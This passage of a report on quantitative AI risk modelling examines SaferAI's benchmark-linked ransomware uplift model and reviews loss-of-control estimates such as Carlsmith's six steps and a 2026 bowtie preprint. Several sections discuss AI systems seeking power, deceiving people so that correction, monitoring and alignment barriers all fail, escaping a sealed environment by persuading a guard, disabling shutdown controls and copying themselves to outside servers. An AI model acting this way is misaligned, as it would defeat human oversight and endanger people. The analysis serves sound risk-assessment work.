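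To estimate the number of groups doing this without AI, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups attacked businesses of the right size, that 40% of those both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those got in by the route in the scenario. This leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. With less and more generous assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1 to 40.

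The model's figure for how often each group attacks is based on three estimates. Ten people have enough working time for about 150 attempts a year. Working backwards from reported successes gives 350, and working backwards from the income a group would need gives 400. The model uses 200, with a range from 75 to 500. However, both of the higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, while the final calculation uses 6.4%. At 6.4%, those estimates would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

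The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as in an event tree. The steps are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives. The criminals have to get into the network (60%), run malicious code (50%), gain administrator rights (70%), spread to other machines (65%) and encrypt the files (80%). Together these give about 11%, and four further steps, such as copying the data out, lower it to 6.4%. Murray and colleagues left out objectives the criminals could do without. They also left out avoiding detection, because it already affects the chance of success at several other steps.

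Attackers can carry out some steps by more than one method. The risk models use an OR gate if the attackers can try every method and a CHOICE gate if they have to commit to one. If two independent methods each work half the time, the chance of success is 75% with an OR gate and 50% with a CHOICE gate. The researchers decided against drawing a detailed tree for one typical company's network because it would have represented other networks poorly and required too many estimates.

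A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. About $165,000 of this is ransom, since 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The other $650,000 is the cost of recovery, including lost business. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the annual loss is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}$$

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each of these baselines. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false and had made large changes. For example, they had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. That is still ten percentage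 points above the original value, so a reviewer might not notice an honest error of that size.

### Connecting the factors to benchmark scores

Nobody has measured how many more ransomware attacks succeed when the criminals have a particular AI model, so SaferAI used benchmark scores as indirect evidence. From 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, which uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They linked each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant. For instance, the estimated chance of getting into a network depends on the BountyBench score, and the estimated chance of spreading through it depends on the Cybench score.

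Some of the links are weak. For example, the modelled size of a ransom depends on Cybench scores because the benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might strengthen the criminals' position. The researchers doubted that either benchmark had much to do with ransoms.

They then ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench they used the fastest human team's solving time, and for BountyBench they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the results. Experts answered questions such as how likely the criminals would be to get into the network if a given task were the hardest an AI model could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten.

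In the Bayesian network, the benchmark levels are parents of the factors. For an AI model at level *B*, the probability that an attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{success} \mid B) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where *sᵢ* means that the attackers succeed at step *i*. Each probability depends on the previous step as well as on the AI model. This is enough only if success at the previous step implies success at all the earlier ones, so experts have to read the question that way.

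The analyst can set the network to a known score, or give each level a probability when the score is uncertain. This network does less than those described earlier in this report. Murray and colleagues point out that it can't answer other questions about the attack, such as how likely one step was to succeed given that another did. The analyst therefore can't use it to reason backwards from an incident, as they could with the coding agent's network. The network's main advantage over a tree is that one new benchmark score updates every factor that depends on it.

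Choosing the right level for a real AI model was awkward. The best published result on BountyBench was from an OpenAI agent that found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The experts therefore estimated the effect of a hypothetical AI model with a different pattern of abilities. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure was imperfect and that the agent had three tries at each task in the published results.

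### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario of ransomware against small businesses. It had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol has four questions per estimate and two rounds, which brought the total to 400 numbers per expert. The researchers had already reduced the work by leaving out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

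The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new criminals, because the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is getting the gang to accept you. LockBit, once the most active gang, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could use old ransomware code and work without a gang. The experts also disagreed about how often groups would attack. AI could speed up the technical work that takes most of a group's time, but more frequent attacks would attract more attention from the police.

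The disagreement about the quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. It stayed about the same for the probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't go above 100%.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave identical answers for one factor at every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people aware of their disagreement might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since an outlier may be right.

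For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. To test this approach, SaferAI also had them estimate the scenario that the nine people had worked on. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage all at half the human figures, their estimate of the loss would be an eighth as high. If all three were 70% lower, it would be about one thirty-seventh as high. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Close agreement on the probabilities therefore gave little assurance about the total.

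The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI model that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense under the rules of the exercise, because such a model could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggested that the simulated experts might have been influenced by how relevant each task seemed to the attack. The ranking of the tasks could also have been wrong.

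### What the simulations found

For ransomware against small businesses, 100,000 runs with the simulated experts' estimates gave these results.

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely annual loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Both benchmarks fully solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million with AI isn't comparable to the $102 million without it. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. Murray and colleagues instead compared the averages with and without AI.

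On that measure, AI at its October 2025 level increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud, where the simulated experts expected AI to help with researching victims and writing personalized emails. The estimates were even higher for an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The researchers had picked attacks in which they expected AI to help, so the proportion of scenarios with increased risk doesn't measure how often AI helps attackers.

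The increases had different causes in different scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, since the simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts. Initial access to the victim's network was among the most important steps in many scenarios at the October 2025 level, but in some scenarios the probability of success at this step fell.

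SaferAI included two pairs of scenarios to see whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this, because the number of groups attacking small businesses grew while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For electricity companies, more capable AI drew proportionally more attackers to the large target, but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

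The comparisons with the baseline are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. In the ransomware table, the 95th percentile for October 2025 is about 200 times the 5th. Some of that uncertainty cancels out in a comparison. If there were really 40 ransomware groups instead of 10, and AI increased their number by the same percentage, losses with and without AI would both be four times as high, and their ratio would stay the same. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thought the results could help set priorities.

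### Why two of the risks fell

The estimated risk fell with October 2025 AI in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts' reasons partly explain the drop. They thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, although they also expected a top state unit to limit such problems.

The rest came from the width of their ranges. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values that raised the average. The simulated experts were given these ranges but often produced narrower, more symmetrical ones, which removed the tail.

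The range for the number of ransomware groups shows how much this can matter. Suppose, for simplicity, that a PERT distribution has limits of 1 and 40 with a most likely value of 10. Its mean is

$$\frac{1 + 4 \times 10 + 40}{6} = 13.5$$

If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives limits of 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. Making the same change to the number of attempts and the damage would reduce the estimated loss by about 59% without changing any best guess.

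The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous. The same effect lowered individual factors in three other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it, so some of the reported increases are probably too small. The comparison would have been fairer if the same simulated experts had also estimated the baseline, because any habit of giving narrow ranges would then have affected both sets of estimates.

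### What the risk models leave out

SaferAI kept the risk models simple so that people could follow and criticise them. It set the leak term to zero, so any attack route missing from the risk model adds nothing to the estimate. It also treated each step as either succeeding or failing completely, as in an ordinary event tree.

The factors depend on one another only in limited ways. The estimated number of attackers can rise with the AI model's capability because it has its own link to a benchmark. But within a single run, drawing a high chance of success doesn't raise the number of attackers, although easier profits would presumably attract more of them. Murray and colleagues noted that they had not measured this dependence.

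The risk models keep defences fixed while AI improves the attacks. The reason given is that attackers probably adopt new tools faster than defenders. That may be reasonable for a small business over a few months, but it is less reasonable over several years, or for a large software company that can use the same AI model to find and repair its own flaws. The risk models also give every attacker full access to the AI model's abilities, with no safeguards. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from using the AI model, the increase in risk would be roughly half as large.

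The results also probably understate extreme losses, because the experts' ranges covered only the average damage.

Comparing everything with a baseline causes problems when an attack doesn't happen without AI. Murray and colleagues gave the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of uplift still gives zero. The analyst would have to estimate the number of attackers without any past record. An attack that nobody has imagined would not be in the list of scenarios.

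### Whether the benchmarks can still tell AI models apart

The October 2025 level is more than a year out of date, and much stronger AI models have since appeared. An analyst can enter newer scores without consulting the experts again, which was one reason for using benchmarks. This works only until AI models reach the top of the scale.

Cybench scores had already risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The hardest Cybench task that the experts considered ranks 38th of 42, from easiest to hardest. If an analyst converts overall scores to levels as SaferAI did, any two AI models that solve at least 38 tasks will get the same estimates for every factor linked to Cybench.

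The scale is also coarse lower down, because the human experts considered only five Cybench tasks, including the 24th and the 34th but none in between. An AI model that solved 24 tasks would count the same as one that solved 33, unless the analyst interpolated between the experts' answers. On BountyBench the top level is harder to reach, because the ranks are added up and an AI model must solve all 47 tasks to get the highest total.

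When an AI model reaches the top of both scales, the benchmarks are saturated, so the estimates for that model are closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Murray and colleagues' rule is to choose only benchmarks on which the best AI models score well below the maximum. To keep following it, SaferAI has to replace a benchmark when AI models solve it and then ask experts about the new tasks, which could take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

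### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

As a much simpler approach, critics have suggested describing the AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking them how much damage it will do in a year. The experts could use everything they know about the model, including abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. They could also allow for how attackers and defenders would react, which the multiplication leaves out.

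These reactions could easily change the answer. If AI doubled the chance of success in the ransomware scenario from 6.4% to 12.8% and nothing else changed, the annual loss would double to about $205 million. If the higher profits also attracted 50% more groups, it would be about $307 million. If businesses then improved their backups and halved the damage from each attack, it would fall to about $154 million. An expert can at least try to weigh such effects when estimating the total, but not when estimating a single step.

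SaferAI's researchers replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed more on the answers. A broad question might also lead each expert to imagine a different attack, which would make their disagreement hard to interpret. They cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which people made better estimates when they broke a problem into parts, but conceded that it might not apply to risk models like theirs. Defenders also need to know which step contributes most to the risk, which a single total wouldn't show.

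The critics did not think easier agreement was a good reason to ask narrow questions. If experts agree about each step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine or about something the risk model omits. The analyst's choice of structure then hides that disagreement, and the result looks more certain than the experts are. The critics thought it was more important to include every consideration that could greatly change the answer than to make the calculation easy to follow.

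The researchers agreed that fixed defences and fixed behaviour were probably the biggest weakness of their risk models, but doubted that experts would handle these effects well in their heads. Copulas could link the factors, but poor estimates of the links might do more harm than good. The researchers also called the reliance on two benchmarks a major limitation and said they were working on adding other evidence, such as exercises on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

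Murray and colleagues had already described a disadvantage of very small steps. When experts estimate a narrow part of an attack, they may each picture a different method, and the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could happen. An estimate for a larger step can include methods nobody has listed. The researchers therefore stopped dividing a step when they thought the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removed.

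The two approaches have different advantages, so an analyst could use both, and SaferAI's researchers said they would like to. If experts' direct estimates of the total were ten times higher than the product of their estimates for the steps, the experts could explain what they had included that the risk model had left out. The researchers had not yet tried this because of the time and money it would take.

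### Measuring cost instead of probability

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how much AI reduces the resources needed for cyberattacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers had tried to use AI. According to Murray and colleagues, the researchers divide typical attacks into stages, ask experts which ones are bottlenecks, and measure how much less those require with AI. A bottleneck is any step that takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

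Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $40,000 pays for specialists to find a flaw in the victim's software. If AI cut that part by three-quarters, the whole attack would cost $70,000. If AI instead made a $2,000 step free, the attack would still cost $98,000, however well the AI model performed that step.

Measures of an attack's cost include savings that SaferAI's probabilities can miss. In the ransomware scenario, searching for possible victims has a success rate of 100%, because a group that keeps looking will eventually find one. AI can't raise that probability, but it could shorten the search from a week to an hour. SaferAI's risk model would have to account for the time saved elsewhere, mainly as a larger number of attempts, and the experts would need to remember to include it when estimating that number.

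To estimate the annual loss that results from a 30% saving, an analyst would need to know how many more attacks criminals would launch at the lower cost, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues preferred to use probabilities because probabilities are easier to combine and apply to more kinds of risk, while using costs means converting time, money and knowledge into a common unit. They accepted that cost is a simpler measure of uplift and considered the two approaches complementary. An analyst could use the measured savings to help estimate the number of attempts, which in SaferAI's risk models is based on a benchmark of software flaws and the experts' judgement.

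## Models of losing control of advanced AI

SaferAI could start its ransomware model from a list of known criminals and a record of what their victims had paid. An analyst estimating the chance that people will lose control of an advanced AI system has no such data, because nothing on the scale that worries researchers has happened. Insurers often use a compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss drawn from a distribution. For advanced AI, an analyst would have to estimate both the rate and the distribution without past cases. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining written scenarios with calculation, adds that even describing a harmful event in advance is hard.

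Jackson and colleagues noted that both the structure of loss-of-control scenarios and their most important numbers are contested, and that most analyses express this uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of giving probabilities. Researchers also define "loss of control" differently. Some apply the term to events that cause only minor harm, while others mean the permanent disempowerment of humanity, so two analysts who agree about the risks could still give estimates of 50% and 1%. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) questions how the existing literature uses the concept. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after a book on safety engineering by Nancy Leveson, describes loss of control as easy to grasp in the abstract but hard to analyse.

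### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of scenario. People build an AI system that can improve its own hardware or software, and it does so repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. It then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

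1. Self-improvement can produce such a superintelligence.
2. Someone builds an AI system capable of starting the process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Lower layers of the tree divide some of these conditions further. Barrett and Baum divided the fourth into 30 basic failures by combining three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each could go wrong (such as a flawed theory or a coding error), and two times at which the failure could happen (before or during the self-improvement). They also marked where measures such as review boards for risky research might help.

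They treated each of these events as either true or false and gave none a probability, because they thought that estimating the numbers rigorously would take much more research. Where they were unsure how to join the events, they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". One such gate covers four safety measures that developers could build into the AI system before it starts improving itself. If any one measure is enough, the attempt fails only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, it fails when any one of them does.

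The choice of gate can matter far more than the numbers fed into it. Suppose each of the four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that the attempt fails is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, with an AND gate and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each possible gate. An analyst who thought the two equally likely would get about 38%. That analyst would learn more from finding out which gate was right than from estimating the 30% more precisely.

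Barrett and Baum also assumed that losing control of the world to an AI system would be a catastrophe only if the system used its power badly, though they acknowledged that others might dispute this. A tree with loss of control as its top event would give a higher probability from the same beliefs.

### The MTAIR map of disagreements

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map researchers' disagreements about advanced AI as a network of hypotheses, based on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The network covers how people might build highly capable AI, how quickly it might then improve, whether safety research would help and how things might go wrong. An arrow between two hypotheses means that learning about one should change the estimate for the other, whether or not one causes the other.

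*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains the final parts of the model, which contain two main routes to disaster. Either one AI project or coalition gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or many AI systems gradually gain influence without any of them dominating. The team used the term "loss of control" only for the gradual route.

Some parts of the network are close to calculations. One models whether an AI project could take over just by outgrowing the rest of the world economy. If the project starts with 0.1% of the world economy and the rest stands still, it has to double in size about ten times to pass 50%. That takes ten years if it doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. The project succeeds if its lead over competitors lasts longer than that. The team treated this as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since people have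 often seized power by political manipulation with far fewer resources.

The MTAIR software could accept probabilities and run Monte Carlo simulations, but the team had not collected probabilities from outside experts when it published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. It had found that experts disputed the terms, and estimates of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive are of little use if each expert means something different by it. The team therefore designed a preliminary exercise in which experts sort cards bearing terms from the field into groups and explain their choices. It had tried the exercise only on its own members.

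The team admitted that the network's logic was too black-and-white. For example, it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some AI systems are safe and others are not. Like Barrett and Baum's tree, the network can help two people find where their reasoning diverges, but it does not contain an estimate of the risk.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

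| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
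| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The calculation is the same as for one path through an event tree:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

Carlsmith based each number on an argument. He gave the third step only 40% because he thought developers might manage to train away most visible power-seeking, or restrict what a system could do, even if they never made it completely safe. He gave the fifth step 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity and might provoke a global response. But damage on that scale would also mean that people had failed to stop the problem earlier.

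He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps.

The result doubles if each of the first five probabilities rises by only 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%. Someone who thinks the first two steps have already happened would multiply only the last four, which gives 9.9% with Carlsmith's figures.

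### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics argue that such chains tend to give probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for this problem after a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver went wrong. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

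Yudkowsky blamed such errors mainly on a failure to condition on the earlier steps. A candidate who has won four stages he was expected to lose is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chances at the fifth should rise. People who know this in principle still adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier successes. Carlsmith's fifth step could have the same problem. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, developers and governments have turned out to be worse at controlling them than Carlsmith expected. If that raised the fifth probability from 40% to 70%, the total would rise from 5% to 9%.

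People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% will give a ten-step chain a probability of at most 11%, even if every step is nearly certain. At 95% a step, the same chain would come to about 60%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. A chain also omits any route that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith acknowledged this, called his estimate a lower bound, and thought it should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher.

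Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, so any error must be in the numbers or in the list of routes. Jeff Kaufman made this defence after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament had used the technique all the time.

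Another commenter showed how hard the conditioning is in practice. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the chances of revival. With about 30 probabilities in the estimate, few people could trace every such connection.

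Carlsmith pointed out that using fewer steps has its own bias, because a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he instead estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe, he got 95%. This is a weak test, since he was used to his original six steps and had tried to make all his answers consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to the long or short version and compare their overall estimates.

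### The average and the typical result

Monte Carlo simulation can replace Carlsmith's single estimate of 5% with a distribution. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Froolow, does this by using a spread of probabilities for each step of Carlsmith's chain. As with the coding agent's losses, multiplying several uncertain inputs usually gives a median well below the mean, and readers may be unsure which of the two to treat as the risk.

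The mean and median of the simulated risk estimates have different uses. Imagine ten sealed boxes, nine harmless and one containing a bomb that explodes when anyone opens the box. The median chance of an explosion across the boxes is zero, but a person who has to open one at random faces a 10% chance, which is the mean. Likewise, if the distribution fairly represents what someone believes about AI, that person should use the mean as the probability when deciding how much to spend on prevention. The median is the middle result of the simulation. If it is far below the mean, most of the risk comes from a minority of the runs, so it would be valuable to find out whether the real world resembles them.

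This reading is doubtful when the spread comes from different people's answers. Suppose half the experts give each of the six steps a probability of 90% and the other half give each step 30%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 53% for the first group and 0.07% for the second.

| How the computer draws the six probabilities | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All six from one randomly chosen expert | 27% | No single middle value |
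| Each from a separately chosen expert | 4.7% | 2.0% |

Picking an expert separately for each step hides the disagreement between experts, as it would for the coding agent. Half the experts put the risk at 53%, but only one run in 64 produces that figure. The low median results from this mixing and doesn't show that the experts think the risk is probably about 2%. Carlsmith had noticed a milder form of the problem. Sampling his own ranges gave a narrower spread than combining all the low or all the high values, but it missed some of the correlations between steps.

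A related objection is that disagreement is different from uncertainty. In this example every expert is sure of their numbers, and a wide distribution would misrepresent all of them. The MTAIR team argued, however, that a decision-maker who can't tell which side of a debate is right should treat the debate as uncertainty. That is reasonable for a government choosing a policy, provided the simulation keeps each expert's answers together and the government weights the experts by how much it trusts them.

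### A narrow interval around 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026 used all the parts of a conventional risk assessment to estimate the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It combined a fault tree and an event tree in a "bowtie" diagram, with threats on the left, loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. After 1,000 Monte Carlo runs, the median probability was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. This interval is surprisingly narrow, given that the preprint cites a survey in which experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 80%.

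The calculation is simple enough to repeat. Each of six threats has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and the preprint multiplies the starting probability by the chance that every barrier fails. With its best guesses, the results are:

| Threat | Starting probability | All barriers fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
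| Deception by the AI system | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Permanently fixed bad values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Disabled shutdown controls | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, these add up to 12.4%. The simulated figure is slightly higher because some of the ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

Most of the inputs are the author's interpretations of other people's opinions, and the author notes that many of the numbers do not appear in any source. The 60% chance that an AI system escapes from a sealed computing environment is based partly on informal role-playing, in which a person pretending to be an AI system tried to talk a guard into releasing it. Several other inputs draw on Carlsmith's report or on surveys about AI catastrophe. The preprint cites its agreement with expert estimates as support, but a calculation based on those experts'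 opinions could easily agree with them even if they were all wrong.

The interval is narrow because each barrier's failure probability can vary by only ten percentage points either way and the simulation draws every input independently. Recalculating the result from the published inputs under different assumptions shows how much it depends on these two choices.

| Assumption | Probability of losing control |
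|---|---|
| All inputs vary independently | About 11% to 15% (90% interval) |
| All inputs are high or low together | About 6% to 23% (90% interval) |
| Every input is at its lowest or highest limit | 4% or 30% |
| Best guesses, but each threat's barriers fail together as often as possible | 38% |

The assumption that the estimates are independent is hard to defend, because one person chose the ranges from overlapping sources. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, shifting only the six starting probabilities together moved the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval.

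The last row of the table concerns a different assumption, that the barriers fail independently. There are three barriers against deception: training the AI system to accept correction (which fails 60% of the time), monitoring it (50%) and aligning its goals (45%). If these failures were independent, all three barriers would fail together 13.5% of the time. But an AI system that is good at deceiving people might defeat all three in the same way, and then the joint failure rate could be as high as 45%. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could raise the risk, yet describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

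It also treats the threats as mutually exclusive so that it can add up their results. This is odd, because threats such as power-seeking and deception could easily occur in the same AI system. It also conflicts with the inputs. The starting probabilities of mutually exclusive threats can't total more than 100%, but the upper limits used here add up to 128%, and the total would exceed 100% in roughly one run in eleven.

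A more serious fault is that the severity formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The preprint nevertheless presents the result, 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, as the expected severity if humans do lose control, and concludes that safeguards would usually limit the damage. Without the 12.8% factor, the score is about 14, above the scale's maximum, because the formula adds up the scores of six consequences that can occur together. The low figure is therefore no reason to expect mild outcomes after a loss of control.

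The 12.8% estimate can still serve as a summary of one set of guesses, and anyone can replace those guesses because the inputs are public. The interval from 11.3% to 14.4% is much less useful. It describes how much the total varies if the input ranges are right, the errors are unrelated and the diagram is complete, and the preprint gives little evidence for any of these assumptions.

### Approaches with fewer numbers

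SaferAI put dollar figures on nine kinds of cyberattack but chose not to do the same for loss of control. Replying to a critic of the cyberattack models, Jakub Krys agreed that loss of control is very different from nuclear safety and wrote that SaferAI was taking a more qualitative approach to it. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has worked on warning signs. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the idea of "indications and warning" from intelligence work, where analysts look for early evidence that a threat is developing.

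Warning signs can also give forecasters something to estimate that they can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes interviews in which 21 AI experts helped to build simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. The aim was to find questions whose answers would tell people most about the eventual risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and sees a 20% chance that within three years an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and avoid removal for a month. If that event would raise the forecaster's estimate to 15%, its absence must lower the estimate to 2.5%, because

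$$0.20 \times 15\% + 0.80 \times 2.5\% = 5\%$$

This is most helpful when people disagree. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views of the danger. If a worried forecaster expects the copying incident and a sceptic doesn't, after three years they will know which of them was closer. They still won't know whether 15% was the right estimate to move to, because the catastrophe it refers to may never happen, or may leave nobody able to score the forecast.

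## Checking a risk model when outcomes are scarce

The range of results from a simulation covers only the uncertainties the analyst put into it, not the possibility that the risk model itself is wrong. The analyst may have forgotten a scenario, chosen the wrong gate or made an arithmetic mistake. Analysts can find such errors by comparing predictions with outcomes when events are frequent, as car crashes are, but they need other methods for rare catastrophes.

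### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* means that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should then be

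$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the reader's estimate would hardly change if a refined calculation gave one in a billion.

Both 1% figures are guesses. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all applied the scrutiny of the top journals. It is harder to guess the risk if the argument is flawed, as one of their examples shows. A 1999 analysis put the chance that an American particle collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years,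 two researchers found that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. But their corrected figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues distinguished errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The coding agent's event tree also had a model error. It left out unfamiliar databases, which cause the permission check and the monitor to fail together. Including them doubled the expected losses without changing either program's average miss rate.

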